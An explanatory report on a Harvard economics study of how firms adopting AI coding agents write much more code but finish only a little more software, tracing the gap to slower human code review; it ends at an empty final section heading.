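# Human code review as the bottleneck in the Harvard study of AI coding agents

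## What code review is and what Chen and Stratton studied

AI coding agents are programs that carry out longer programming tasks semi-autonomously. Software firms that adopt them write much more code but finish little or no more software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) trace this gap to code review, the step at which colleagues read a change and decide whether it may join the product. In the current version of the paper, from November 2026, lines of code rise 44% after a firm adopts agents and finished tasks rise 13.7%, a gain the economists call borderline. The newsletter writer Woodruff reported these results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

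Earlier studies had shown that AI speeds up particular tasks, including coding. But a firm makes software through a series of tasks that depend on one another, so speeding up one task increases output only as far as the slower ones can keep up. Pass-through is the share of a gain in coding that becomes a gain in finished software. If engineers write 20% more code and the firm finishes 10% more software, pass-through is one half. To measure it, Chen and Stratton needed records covering each firm's whole process, from the first line of code to the released product. They also tracked employment, and in the August 2026 version of the paper they found no significant change that they could attribute to AI.

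### From task to release

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers save a second delivery address. Someone writes up the request as an issue in Jira, which teams use to track their tasks, and assigns it to an engineer. If the request is part of a larger rebuild of the checkout page, the issue belongs to an epic, a group of issues that together make up a whole feature or project.

The engineer works on a separate copy of the code so that her unfinished work cannot break the shop. Every so often she saves her progress as a commit, a small recorded change. When she thinks the work is ready, she opens a pull request on GitHub, a site where many firms keep their code. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for others to review before it joins the main codebase, the version from which the firm builds its product. One pull request usually holds several commits, and a large issue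 may need several pull requests, so counts of commits, pull requests and issues are not interchangeable.

The developer then waits for a colleague to pick up the pull request, compare the changed lines with the old ones and comment on them. The reviewer might ask what happens if the customer leaves the postcode blank, or why there is no test for addresses abroad. The reviewer ends with a verdict, such as approval or "changes requested". The second formally tells the developer to revise the pull request before anyone approves it. She revises it and the reviewer looks again, which may happen more than once. Code review is this whole process of reading, commenting and approving.

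Once she has her approval, she or a colleague merges the code into the main codebase, and the team deploys it, which means putting it on the machines that customers use. Somebody then marks the Jira issue as resolved. Chen and Stratton use resolved issues as their main measure of finished software because an issue is normally resolved after the work is in production, whereas a commit can be wrong or useless, or never leave the engineer's laptop. Their second measure, for whole projects, is resolved epics.

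Review time is how long a pull request spends in review, but sources differ on when it ends. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), which relays a report by the technology site Ars Technica, describes the August figure as the time from submission to merge. In Woodruff's account, the November figure covers submission to approval. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because an approved change can wait a while before anyone merges it.

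Code review is meant to catch mistakes before they reach customers and, less obviously, to have someone other than the author understand the change and vouch for it. The software engineer Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, argues that the hard part of engineering has moved from writing code to deciding whether to trust it. The effort this takes depends on the setting. He contrasts a solo developer with no users, who can skip most of the checking, with a team that maintains a ten-year-old application, which has customers to lose and a lot of old code that a new change might break.

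Firms set their own rules for who may approve changes. Even where the rules allow many reviewers, familiarity with the code narrows the choice. Woodruff reports that in the November version, someone already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews. Some teams have much tighter rules. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article on the August version, reports that a junior engineer told the economists that only one senior colleague could approve changes on their project and got to the junior's work about once a week. The engineer also said the company had begun requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. This is one anecdote from 21 interviews, as Woodruff points out, so it doesn't establish a trend. But when only one person can approve changes, that person's time limits how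 much the team can release, however fast everyone else writes code.

### Assistants and agents

Chen and Stratton estimate separate effects for AI coding assistants and AI coding agents. An assistant suggests code as the engineer types, or answers questions in a chat. An agent carries out longer tasks semi-autonomously. In the delivery-address example, an assistant might fill in the few lines that check a postcode. An agent could start from the text of the Jira issue and make the entire change across all the files involved, ready for a pull request.

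An engineer who used an AI assistant has at least accepted each suggestion individually, but one who used an agent may have only skimmed the resulting code. If so, the reviewer is the first person to read it closely.

Chen and Stratton had already distinguished interactive tools, such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor, from agentic ones, such as Codex and Devin, in *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, an earlier post for Jellyfish, the analytics company that supplies their data. The post examined whether interactive tools free engineers for planning, scoping and other higher-level work. Using the text of roughly 17 million Jira issues from 500 firms, the economists sorted tasks into those that AI could readily help with (mostly coding that needs little knowledge of the company) and those it could not. The first group made up 54% of a worker's monthly tasks before adoption,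 and its share rose by one percentage point afterward, so there was no visible sign that the tools freed engineers from coding. Chen and Stratton warned that agents might have vastly different effects.

In the August version of the paper, assistants brought only small increases in code, and in the November version their effect on resolved issues was, in Woodruff's summary, essentially zero. With agents, Chen and Stratton report a large rise in code and a bottleneck in review, so the rest of this report mostly concerns agents.

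### The paper, its data and its versions

Fiona Chen and James Stratton are doctoral candidates at Harvard, Chen in business economics and Stratton in economics. The front page of their study, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm: Bottlenecks in Software Production*, labels it a "job market paper". In economics, this is the research a candidate presents as the main evidence of ability when applying for posts. Chen is applying in the 2026–2027 season. Such papers tend to change as they circulate, and the pair have revised theirs repeatedly. They thank seminar audiences at Google, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere for comments.

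Three programmes funded the research: the Stripe Economics of AI Fellowship, the Stone Program in Wealth Distribution, Inequality, and Social Policy at the Harvard Kennedy School, and the AI at Work Program of Schmidt Sciences. Jellyfish, which is not listed as a funder, contributed the data and the expertise of several of its staff.

Jellyfish sells a platform on which companies monitor the activity of their engineering teams. The platform joins five kinds of record:

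- personnel information
- code histories from systems such as GitHub
- tasks from trackers such as Jira
- meetings from calendars such as Google Calendar
- use of the AI tools GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code

Nearly every step of the delivery-address change would leave a record in one of these. The economists count such records of coding activity, Jira issues and calendar entries as "work events", so they did not have to ask engineers how productive they felt. The platform also records when each firm adopted a tool, which let the economists compare firms that had adopted one with firms that had not yet done so.

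Jellyfish, which supplied the data, could benefit commercially from the findings. Its customers are managers who want to know what their spending on AI brings in, and a large gap between code written and software finished gives them a reason to buy measurement tools. According to Chen and Stratton's acknowledgements, the research agreement required Jellyfish to review the manuscript solely to verify that it disclosed no proprietary information. Jellyfish did not review the scientific content, so under these terms it could not have softened a finding. The economists worked with aggregated and anonymized data, and the conclusions are theirs alone.

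A different problem is that the firms in Chen and Stratton's earlier post were Jellyfish clients that had opted into research. Woodruff presumes that companies willing to pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than the typical software company. That seems right, so the results may apply more to well-run review than to careless review.

The paper has gone through several versions, and their numbers differ enough to cause confusion. Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), a German podcast episode on the study, confirms Woodruff's counts of firms and engineers for the newest version.

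| Version | Date | Sample | Period of the data | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | January 7, 2026 | – | – | Chen and Stratton |
| Preliminary version | – | 100,000 engineers, 500 companies | – | Jellyfish |
| August version | August 4, 2026 | 718 firms, about 700,000 workers, about 300 million work events | January 2021 to March 2026 | Chen and Stratton |
| November version | November 14, 2026 | 655 firms, 720,542 engineers, 445 million work events | January 2021 to August 2026 | Woodruff |

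The preliminary version may be the January one, since Jellyfish's post about it has no date. The samples are harder to reconcile. Between the preliminary and August versions, the number of people grew sevenfold while the number of firms grew by less than half, which suggests that the economists changed whom they count. Between August and November, the number of firms fell and the number of events rose by almost half. The November sample covers five more months than the sixty-three in August, but that alone is unlikely to explain these changes. The November sample is therefore probably not the August sample with a few months added, and a difference between their results may not reflect any change at the firms over the summer.

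The argument also developed, and by August Chen and Stratton had put review at the centre of the paper. In its post on the preliminary version, Jellyfish reported faster coding, no significant increase in features shipped and no observable shift toward higher-value work, but had no firm explanation. It included code review in one list of possible limits, alongside requirements gathering, design decisions, testing, deployment and coordination across teams. It also suggested that engineers might be spending the time saved on more careful work, that companies might be keeping AI away from important projects, or that it might be too soon to tell. Jellyfish said that pull requests were moving through the pipeline faster, while Chen and Stratton report the opposite for agents in August. The post refers only to "AI coding tools", so it is hard to know how much of the discrepancy comes from grouping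 assistants and agents together.

The estimate of finished software also changed between the August and November versions. In August, Chen and Stratton found no statistically significant increase after firms adopted agents, and they ruled out an increase larger than 12% of the baseline mean. The 13.7% that Woodruff quotes from the November version is just above that limit. "No more software" was a fair summary of the August results, but "perhaps a little more" fits the November results better.

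Most people who have heard of the study heard of it in October 2026, when the press covered it, but no version of the paper is from that month. Chen and Stratton do have an October 2026 paper, *Task Assignment and Career Advancement*, which Chen lists on her site, but it is separate work. The Ars Technica report reached Slashdot on October 12. The same day, Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, wrote on the technology site TechRadar that reviewing was the next bottleneck, and Pipeline Mag followed two days later. The figures reported that month, such as 30% more code, come from the August version. The Slashdot and Pipeline Mag articles link to the address where the economists post their current text, so anyone who follows either link to check the 30% figure will now find a different number.

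## How the study measured the gap between code written and work finished

Chen and Stratton estimated how much code a firm would have written without coding agents by looking at what happened over the same months at firms that adopted them later or not at all. They needed this estimate to work out how much of any increase was due to the agents. A firm that adopts agents in January might also write more code by June because it won a large contract, hired better engineers, or had a slow autumn before adopting them.

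### Comparing early and late adopters

Economists call this method staggered difference-in-differences. In an invented example, a firm called Alder gives its engineers agents in January, and another called Birch does so in July. The figures are lines of code per engineer per month.

| Firm | October to December | January to June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder (agents from January) | 5,000 | 6,800 | +1,800 |
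| Birch (no agents until July) | 4,000 | 4,300 | +300 |

Alder's engineers wrote 1,800 more lines a month once they had agents. But Birch's engineers wrote 300 more without agents, perhaps because the whole industry had a busy spring. If Alder's engineers would also have gained 300 lines without agents, the agents account for the other 1,500, which is 30% of Alder's starting level. The calculation uses only the changes, so it doesn't matter that Alder's engineers wrote more than Birch's to begin with.

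The same arithmetic works for finished software. Say Alder's engineers went from 10 resolved issues a month to 11, and Birch's from 8 to 8.5. The agents then account for half an issue of Alder's increase, or 5% of its starting level. Pass-through in this example is 5 divided by 30, or one sixth.

"Staggered" refers to the different adoption dates. When Birch gets its agents in July, it stops being a useful comparison for Alder, but its own gain can be compared with the change at a third firm, Cedar, which still has no agents. Alder would be a poor comparison for Birch because Alder's engineers may still be getting better at using agents, and subtracting their continuing gains would make the agents at Birch seem less effective than they are. Hundreds of firms adopted agents in different months, so many such comparisons are possible, and the published estimate is an average over them.

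In practice a regression does all the subtraction at once. For their earlier post on assistants, Chen and Stratton ran one on monthly records for each worker, with this general form:

outcome = worker's usual level + month's general level + β × adopted + error

Here "adopted" is 1 in months when the worker's firm has the tool and 0 otherwise. The first term removes lasting differences between workers, and the second removes whatever affected everyone in a given month, such as the Christmas holidays. β is the average change that goes with adoption after both are removed. Economists have since refined this kind of regression so that firms like Alder don't serve as the comparison group for firms like Birch.

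*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 code repositories before and after they began working with agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers in repositories without agents. Without this comparison group, the changes would have looked like an effect of the agents. Awan concluded that reviewing habits were changing across software development generally.

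### Whether the comparison is fair

The subtraction is accurate only if Alder, without agents, would have gained the same 300 lines as Birch. Chen and Stratton explicitly assume that without adoption, firms that adopted early, late or never would have followed similar trajectories. This can't be tested directly, because nobody can observe Alder's spring without agents. Researchers can check whether two groups of firms moved together before either adopted agents. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but this doesn't prove that they would have continued to move together.

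Suppose Alder bought agents because it had just won a big contract, and its engineers would have written 800 more lines a month even without them. Subtracting Birch's 300 would then give an estimate of 1,500 lines added by the agents, when they had added 1,000.

Chen and Stratton defend the comparison by arguing that the adoption date depends heavily on procurement. Before a company turns on a new tool, it gathers information, gets approval from its security and legal staff, and usually has a small group try the tool. These steps take much longer at some firms than at others, and Chen and Stratton argue that the differences plausibly have nothing to do with how fast a firm is growing. Birch is a very good comparison for Alder if it adopted the tool six months later only because its legal review was slower.

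That seems right about delays, but it doesn't cover when a firm starts the process. A firm with a lot of work may well start sooner, and it may also tell its lawyers to hurry. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), a study of how GitHub Copilot affects employment, also relies on slow procurement but handles this problem more carefully. It uses GitHub's records of contract reviews to compare firms that came up for review earlier with firms that came up later. A firm probably has less control over when its contract is reviewed than over when it adopts Copilot. The study still warns that the effects of adopting AI are hard to separate from the effects of whatever led a firm to adopt it.

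A firm may also change other things when it adopts agents. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) concerns a company with a "2x mandate", where developers were adopting AI tools while management pressed for more output. At such a company, the agents and the pressure arrive at about the same time, so comparing adoption dates can't easily separate their effects. Some accompanying changes arguably belong in the estimate because they result from using agents, unlike a reorganization that happens to fall in the same month. For example, one interviewed engineer's employer started requiring senior approval for AI-generated code, and the resulting delay is part of the agents' effect on that firm.

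### Whole firms and individual users

Chen and Stratton measure adoption by firm, so an adopting firm's figures include engineers who never open the tool. In their earlier post, they dated adoption from the day a firm began using a business licence for GitHub Copilot or Cursor. If half of a firm's 100 engineers use agents and write 60% more code, while the other half carry on as before, the firm's average rises by 30%, assuming everyone started from the same level. A study of individual users would report 60%, and both numbers would be correct.

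Chen and Stratton say this is probably why their estimates are at the low end of recent research. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a cumulative 180% rise in commits among individual users across three generations of tools, compared with 20% for agents in the August version of the Harvard paper. Private use probably lowers the firm-level figure a little further. If engineers at Birch paid for their own subscriptions in the spring, Birch wasn't really a firm without agents, and its 300 extra lines already included some of the effect.

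The firm is still a better unit of comparison than the developer for studying bottlenecks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* compares the number of pull requests each developer opened per month before and after they took up AI, then subtracts the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same. This gives a cleaner estimate of what the tool does for its user. But if a developer with an agent opens twice as many pull requests, her colleagues have to review them, and some of their own work will wait. Comparing her with those colleagues would count their delay as part of her advantage, whereas comparing whole firms includes both her gain and their loss in the firm's total.

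Counting the whole firm as the adopter also avoids self-selection among its engineers. Those who try a new tool first are often the keen ones, or the ones whose work happens to suit it.

### The estimates

The table gives the estimated effects of adoption in the August version, as Chen and Stratton report them, and in the November version, as Woodruff reports them.

| Outcome | Assistants, August | Agents, August | Agents, November |
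|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12%, not significant | +30% | +44% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% | – |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | small rise, not significant | small rise, not significant | +13.7%, borderline |
| Resolved epics | small rise, not significant | small rise, not significant | – |

With agents, all three measures of coding rose significantly in the August version, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce increases of that size.

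With assistants, only the rise in commits was statistically significant, even though the estimated rise in lines of code was larger. Line counts vary widely, partly because an engineer can add thousands of lines in an afternoon by copying in someone else's library, so even a 12% rise is hard to distinguish from chance.

In August, the estimates for issues and epics after firms adopted agents were slightly positive but not significant, meaning they were too imprecise to rule out no effect. The 12% ceiling that Chen and Stratton set is presumably the top of the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data. So a firm might have been finishing 8% more software in August, but was very unlikely to be finishing 30% more.

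Epics take even longer than issues to show an effect, because an epic can take months to finish. A project that engineers began with agents in early 2026 may well have been unfinished when the August data stopped in March, so a null result for epics is weaker evidence than the same result for issues.

The November estimates are all higher, but Woodruff gives no confidence intervals for them and leaves out commits and epics. The 13.7% estimate for resolved issues is above the August upper limit, but the two versions are probably consistent. If "borderline" means that the 95% interval only just reaches zero, the interval runs from about zero to about 27%, and a true increase of 10% would fit both versions.

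If the estimate is right, a firm with 100 engineers finishes roughly as much software as it would otherwise have needed 114 to finish. Woodruff understates this by describing the amount of software reaching the customer as only a tiny bit higher. The increase is small only compared with the 44%, and the finding is that firms finish much less additional software than the additional code would suggest.

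Staff cuts could have produced the same pattern if the remaining engineers each wrote more code while the firm finished no more work. In August, Chen and Stratton ruled out a fall in employment of more than 2.9% across whole firms. Their estimate for engineers was less precise, ruling out only a fall of more than 13.8%.

### Working out the pass-through

With the November figures, pass-through is 13.7 divided by 44, or 0.31, so a little under a third of the gain in code shows up as a gain in finished software. A firm that used to write 100,000 lines and resolve 100 issues a month would now write 144,000 lines and resolve about 114 issues. At its old rate of 1,000 lines per issue, it would have resolved 144. It now writes about 27% more code for every issue it resolves.

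The August version gives only an upper limit on pass-through, because the gain in output could have been zero. Dividing the 12% ceiling on that gain by the 30% increase in code puts the limit at 0.40. The November estimate of 0.31 is below that limit. Its 13.7% gain in output is above the August ceiling, but its estimate for code is also higher. The two versions therefore agree more closely on pass-through than on their headline numbers.

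Lines of code may be the wrong denominator. Jellyfish found in earlier research that pull requests written with AI help contained 18% more code on average. If agents take more lines to do the same job, some of the 44% increase in lines would not have produced additional software. Pull requests are a safer measure, because each is a piece of work that an engineer considered ready for colleagues to see. Dividing 13.7 by 35.7 gives a pass-through of 0.38, which is somewhat higher than the figure for lines of code, but more than 60% of the gain still does not carry through to finished work. Lines of code per pull request rose only about 6% on these figures, so longer code explains little of the gap.

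All of these ratios are rough because each divides one uncertain number by another, and the numerator is the less certain of the two. If the true rise in issues were between zero and 27%, pass-through measured against lines of code would be between zero and about 0.6.

Even at a firm where review took no time, one would not expect pass-through to reach 1, since many issues involve little or no coding. As a rough guide, Chen and Stratton's earlier post classed 54% of monthly tasks as open to AI help. Suppose engineers resolved 44% more of those tasks and no more of any others. The total would then rise by about 24%. The actual estimate of 13.7% is well below 24%, but closer to it than to 44%. A low pass-through therefore doesn't by itself show that code review is the bottleneck. To show that, Chen and Stratton needed separate evidence about what happens to a pull request after an engineer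 submits it.

Doubts about the comparison between early and late adopters weaken the individual estimates more than they weaken the finding of a gap. If growing firms adopted first, and growth alone would have raised both their code and their resolved issues by 5 percentage points, removing those points would leave 39% more code and 8.7% more issues. Pass-through would fall from 0.31 to 0.22, so the true gap would be wider than the published one. If the early adopters were struggling firms instead, adding 5 points to both estimates would raise pass-through to 0.38. The gap would disappear only if something raised the amount of code at adopting firms without raising finished work, or if the count missed finished work. The second is a real possibility, because the count comes from Jira.

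### What a resolved issue leaves out

A count of resolved Jira issues gives the same weight to correcting a spelling mistake on the checkout page as to building the page. If engineers with agents took on bigger tasks, they could be finishing far more software while the number of resolved issues barely changed.

In the August version, Chen and Stratton checked whether the size of issues changed after adoption. They used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need to resolve each issue, and found no evidence that the average prediction changed. Actual time wouldn't have worked as a measure of size, since agents might shorten it and make a big task look small. Slashdot, relaying Ars Technica, describes the result as no "compositional shift" in the size or complexity of issues.

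The test also addresses the opposite concern, that a team could split the same work into more, smaller issues and raise the count without producing more software. The typical issue would then be shorter, but on average it wasn't.

How well the test works depends on what information the prediction uses. Chen and Stratton's earlier post labelled tasks from their text descriptions, and if the predicted lengths also rest on text, a change in how people write issues could distort them. Such a change is plausible, since Awan found that developers' descriptions of their pull requests grew by 76.8% after they started working with agents, relative to the comparison group. An engineer who writes Jira issues as instructions for an agent would probably spell out details she once left to a colleague's common sense, which might make a small task look like a large one.

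Atlassian, the company that makes Jira, has described something similar on one of its own teams. Five people built a product with agents and wrote nearly five times as many Jira tickets per person as in a comparable traditional project. They had expected to write only a few more than usual to keep the agents on track. The amount of software per engineer also rose about fivefold, so the tickets roughly kept pace with the product. But one team at Atlassian is not a representative sample. Another team could write many more tickets without producing more software, which would make the 13.7% too high. The figure would be too low if engineers stopped writing tickets for small jobs because the agent could do them on the spot.

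Even a perfect count of finished tasks wouldn't measure what the tasks were worth. If companies mostly use AI for bug backlogs and maintenance, as Jellyfish suggests many do, an additional resolved issue may be worth less than the average one. If engineers use the time they save to test or clean up old code, much of that benefit wouldn't show up as additional resolved issues. An issue also still counts as resolved if the change later brings down the website, and Woodruff points out that the paper contains no data on such incidents.

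### Which firms the results describe

All the firms in the sample are Jellyfish customers, but this does not undermine the comparison because it is true of both early and late adopters. The result is harder to apply to less disciplined companies, where reviewers might approve the extra code without checking it carefully. The count of resolved issues would then rise much faster, at least until something broke, and pass-through could exceed 0.31 without the companies' own customers being any better off.

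Monitoring could also affect the numbers directly, since engineers who know that a dashboard counts their commits and closed issues have some reason to produce more of both. The method removes this effect if the incentive is the same before and after adoption. But a manager who has just paid for agents is likely to watch the dashboard more closely, and engineers may respond by splitting their commits or opening pull requests sooner. The measured gain in code would then be larger than the real gain. Resolved issues are harder to fake, because resolving one normally requires the work to be in production.

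The group of firms without agents also shrinks as the technology spreads. Early on, an adopter can be compared with many ordinary companies that haven't started using agents yet. Later, the remaining non-adopters may be banks with strict security rules or companies in trouble, and their trajectories may be a poor guide to those of other firms. The November version follows firms for five more months as agents spread, so this problem probably affects its estimates more than those from August.

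## How review changed: time, changes requested and comments

GitHub records when an engineer opens a pull request, when colleagues comment on it or give a verdict, and when somebody merges it. Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted agents earlier with firms that adopted them later. After adoption, pull requests spent longer in review, and reviewers requested changes to more of them and commented more on each.

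The table gives the estimated effects of adopting agents. Pipeline Mag and Slashdot report the August figures, and Woodruff reports the November ones.

| Measure | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Time from submission to merge | +49% | – |
| Time from submission to approval | – | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | – | +59.9% |
| Active review | – | +58.5% |
| Share of pull requests with changes requested | from 13% to about 25% | – |
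| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Size of pull requests | no significant change | – |
| Share of workers who review | +14% | – |

### Time in review

Some retellings of the August version give 49% as the rise in comments. It is the rise in review time, and comments rose 35%, as WinFuture's *Programmier-KI produziert zwar mehr Code, aber nicht mehr Software* (2026) correctly reports. (The summary box above that article has a different slip, crediting coding assistants with the 30% rise in code that followed the adoption of agents.)

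The press accounts give the increase only as a percentage, without the starting length. A rise from seven days to about 10.4 (7 × 1.49) would match it, but so would a rise from two days to about three. The examples below use seven days for illustration.

The 49% is also a change in the average, which a few very slow pull requests can raise a lot. If 95% of a firm's pull requests take two days and the other 5% are forgotten and take 100, the average is 6.9 days. If the forgotten share grows to 8.5%, the average rises to 10.3 days, an increase of about 50%, although the typical pull request still takes two days. Real firms probably see both slower ordinary reviews and more forgotten pull requests.

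The November version separates the wait for a reviewer from the review that follows. A draft's quality has little effect on the wait because nobody has read it yet, although a reviewer may put off a pull request that looks as if an agent wrote it. The 59.9% rise in waiting therefore mostly reflects how busy reviewers are with other work. GitHub doesn't record when a reviewer starts or stops reading, so "active review" is presumably the time from the reviewer's first response to the approval, including any days the author spends on revisions.

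The three November figures are slightly inconsistent if the time to approval is just the wait plus the active review. That total would have risen by between 58.5% and 59.9%, but Woodruff gives 56.1%. The measures must therefore differ in what they cover or in how the economists calculated them. The time to approval may include something else, such as automated tests that run before anyone can start reviewing. If that made up 5% of the original time and didn't change, the total would rise by about 56%. Or each figure may cover a different set of pull requests, since one that a colleague approves at first glance has a wait but hardly any active review. The mismatch is about three percentage points, and on any of these explanations both the wait and the active review grew by more than half.

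The 49% increase in the August version includes the wait between approval and merge, while the 56.1% increase in the November version does not. The two samples also differ, so the higher figure doesn't show that review slowed further over the summer. If the wait after approval made up a tenth of the total and agents had no effect on it, the time to approval would have risen by 54% in the August version, close to the November estimate.

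### Pull requests sent back

Before adoption, reviewers formally requested changes on 13% of pull requests. In the August version, adopting agents raised that share by 12 percentage points, to about 25%, which Chen and Stratton call "nearly doubling".

Some accounts misreport the near doubling in the share of pull requests sent back for changes as a near doubling of requests for review. A request for review is, in effect, a pull request, and the number of pull requests rose by only 23%. Pipeline Mag reports the figure correctly in the body of its article, but its summary has "changes requested per pull request" nearly doubling, which is a different quantity. A pull request sent back three times has three requests for changes but counts only once towards the share.

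The increase looks even larger when combined with the growth in pull requests. Before agents, reviewers at a firm that opened 100 pull requests a month would have formally requested changes on 13 of them, leaving 87. With agents, the same firm would open 123, and reviewers would formally request changes on about 31, leaving about 92. The number with requested changes more than doubles, while the number without them rises by only 6%. This estimate is rough because it multiplies two averages that may come from somewhat different mixes of firms, but it suggests that the extra pull requests bring a lot of extra revision.

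Chen and Stratton's estimate of a 12-point rise covers all pull requests at an adopting firm, including those that engineers wrote by hand, so it doesn't show that agents wrote the ones reviewers sent back. A request for changes also doesn't always mean that the code is bad. Many reviewers skip the formal request, leave a comment such as "could you add a test here?" and wait for the author to do it. A team that becomes stricter about AI-generated code may start making formal requests for the same kind of problem, and Pipeline Mag acknowledges that stricter standards could explain part of the rise.

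Returning more pull requests for changes would lengthen the average review even if nothing else changed. If a returned pull request takes three times as long as one that passes the first time, raising the share returned from 13% to 25% adds 19% to the average. To account for the whole 49% increase, a returned pull request would have to take nearly ten times as long. More rounds of revision therefore probably explain some of the delay, and the rest seems to come from something else, most likely the wait for a reviewer.

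### Comments and size

Comments per pull request rose 35% in the August version of the paper and 38.6% in the November version. Because the number of pull requests also rose, total comments at an adopting firm would be about 66% higher on the August figures and 88% higher on the November ones. Someone has to read all these comments, and the pull request's author has to answer most of them or change the code.

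It is less clear how much more human reviewers were writing. AI review tools produced 23.3% of review comments by March 2026. If the 35% increase includes those comments, human comments per pull request may hardly have increased.

The comments are also not independent evidence that review got harder, because a reviewer who asks for changes normally explains what is wrong. If a returned pull request gets about six times as many comments as one that passes, the larger share of returned pull requests would explain the entire 35%. That ratio is plausible because many approvals come with no comment or only one.

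In the August version, the size of pull requests did not change significantly, so there is no clear sign that larger pull requests caused the longer reviews and extra comments. Pipeline Mag concludes that reviewers are not just reading more and that each draft needs more repair. The conclusion about repair is reasonable, though the article presents it as an interpretation of averages, not something the economists measured. The claim about reading is true of a single pull request, but reviewers still have more to read each week because there are more pull requests. The lack of a significant change in size also does not rule out some growth, such as the roughly 6% more lines per pull request that the August figures imply.

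Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey in which engineers had a different impression, that pull requests are getting bigger. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, and respondents gave impressions rather than line counts. Both results can be true, because an engineer asked about AI probably thinks of the pull requests in which she noticed it, whereas Chen and Stratton average over the whole firm, including the many small changes that nobody remembers. The survey is also more recent than the August data.

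In the same survey, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, which is one possible reason a pull request of unchanged size might take more effort to review. When a colleague has written the code herself, a reviewer can ask her why a puzzling line is there. If an agent wrote it and she only skimmed it, she may not know, and they have to work it out together, which takes time even if the line is correct. So the longer reviews could partly reflect code that is harder to understand, as well as code with more mistakes.

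### Who does the reviewing

Firms responded by having more people review. In the August version, the share of workers who review code rose by 14% after adoption. This is a relative increase, so if 40 of every 100 workers reviewed code before, about 46 would afterwards. It is a count of people, not hours, so someone who reviews one small change a month may count as much as someone who does little else. In the November version, Chen and Stratton also estimate how much labour moved from coding to review, and that shift is considerably larger.

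Total employment stayed roughly flat, but the number of reviewers rose 14% and the number of pull requests rose 23%, so each reviewer had about 8% more pull requests to review. Review time rose much more, by 49%. Either each pull request needed more attention, or reviewers had so little spare time that a small increase in work caused long delays.

Reviewers are hard to add quickly because most reviews, 82.8% in the November version, go to people already familiar with the code. "Familiar" here probably means that the reviewer had written or reviewed the same part of the code before.

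Woodruff's comparison figure is ambiguous. He writes that 17.2% "would have been reviews by someone selected at random", which suggests that 17.2% of randomly chosen reviewers would know the code, and that actual reviewers are nearly five times as likely to know it. But 82.8 and 17.2 add up to exactly 100, so the 17.2% may just be the reviews by people who did not know the code. In that case there is no benchmark, and 82.8% might be unremarkable. On a team of six who all work on the same application, almost any colleague would be familiar with almost any change.

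Woodruff uses the 82.8% figure to argue that a firm can't fix the bottleneck by hiring, since how much it can review depends on how many people understand each part of the system. This seems right in the short run, because a new employee can start using an agent on the first day but may need months to become a useful reviewer of an old billing system. But firms may be choosing familiar reviewers out of habit when less familiar ones could do the job. The figure also doesn't measure any change after adoption, so it can't show that a shortage of familiar reviewers caused the slowdown.

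If such a shortage exists, though, it would help explain the longer waits, because a firm can have enough reviewers in total and still have long queues for some of them. If only one of ten engineers knows the payment code, for example, changes to that code wait for her even when the other nine have nothing to review.

### What the extra days mean

Ten days in review includes time spent waiting as well as the reviewer's work. Suppose the engineer with the delivery-address change opens her pull request on a Monday. A colleague reads it for forty minutes on Thursday and asks for another test, which she adds the following Monday. On Wednesday he checks it for ten minutes, approves the pull request and merges it. He has spent fifty minutes reviewing it over nine days.

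Review time can therefore rise a lot with little or no extra work on each pull request. A standard formula for queues shows how. It assumes that pull requests arrive at random and that some take much longer to review than others:

average time in review = working time per pull request ÷ (1 − share of reviewing time already in use)

If reviewers use 80% of the time they have for reviewing, and each pull request needs one hour of work, a pull request will spend an average of five hours of reviewing time in the queue and under review. If each reviewer then gets 8% more pull requests, they will use 86.4% of their time, and the average will rise by 47% to about 7.4 hours, even though each pull request still needs one hour of work. If the reviewers had been using 50% of their time at the start, the same 8% increase would have raised the average by about 9%.

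This is only an illustration, since real reviewers don't set aside fixed hours and work through a queue in order. But it means the 49% does not by itself show that agents' code is harder to review, since a slightly larger load on busy reviewers could produce a delay of that size. The rise in changes requested is better evidence that each pull request needs more work.

Longer review means more unfinished work at any one time. The number of pull requests in review equals the number opened per week times the number of weeks each one spends in review. A firm that opens 100 a week and merges each after seven days has about 100 in review. If it opens 123 a week and merges each after 10.4 days, it has about 183. On the November figures, the number waiting for approval would slightly more than double. While a change waits, a colleague may merge something that conflicts with it, and when comments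 arrive, its author has to remember what she was doing.

Longer review times alone can't explain why a 44% rise in code led to only a 13.7% rise in finished work. If every change reaches customers three and a half days later than it used to, the firm falls three and a half days behind once. After that, as many changes come out of review each week as go in, so over several months the delay would hardly affect the count of resolved issues.

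Review can hold back output month after month only if it uses up something the firm would otherwise have used to finish software, most obviously people's time. An engineer who is revising a returned pull request or reviewing somebody else's isn't starting the next task, and both activities seem to have grown. Output would also suffer if engineers abandoned more of their pull requests after review. The 49% figure wouldn't reflect this, because it measures time from submission to merge and so excludes pull requests that are never merged. The share of pull requests that are eventually merged would help show whether this happened. If that share stayed constant, the missing output would have to be explained by more pull requests per issue, by the steps after the merge, or by work that Jira doesn't record.

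### Whether the slower review caught more mistakes

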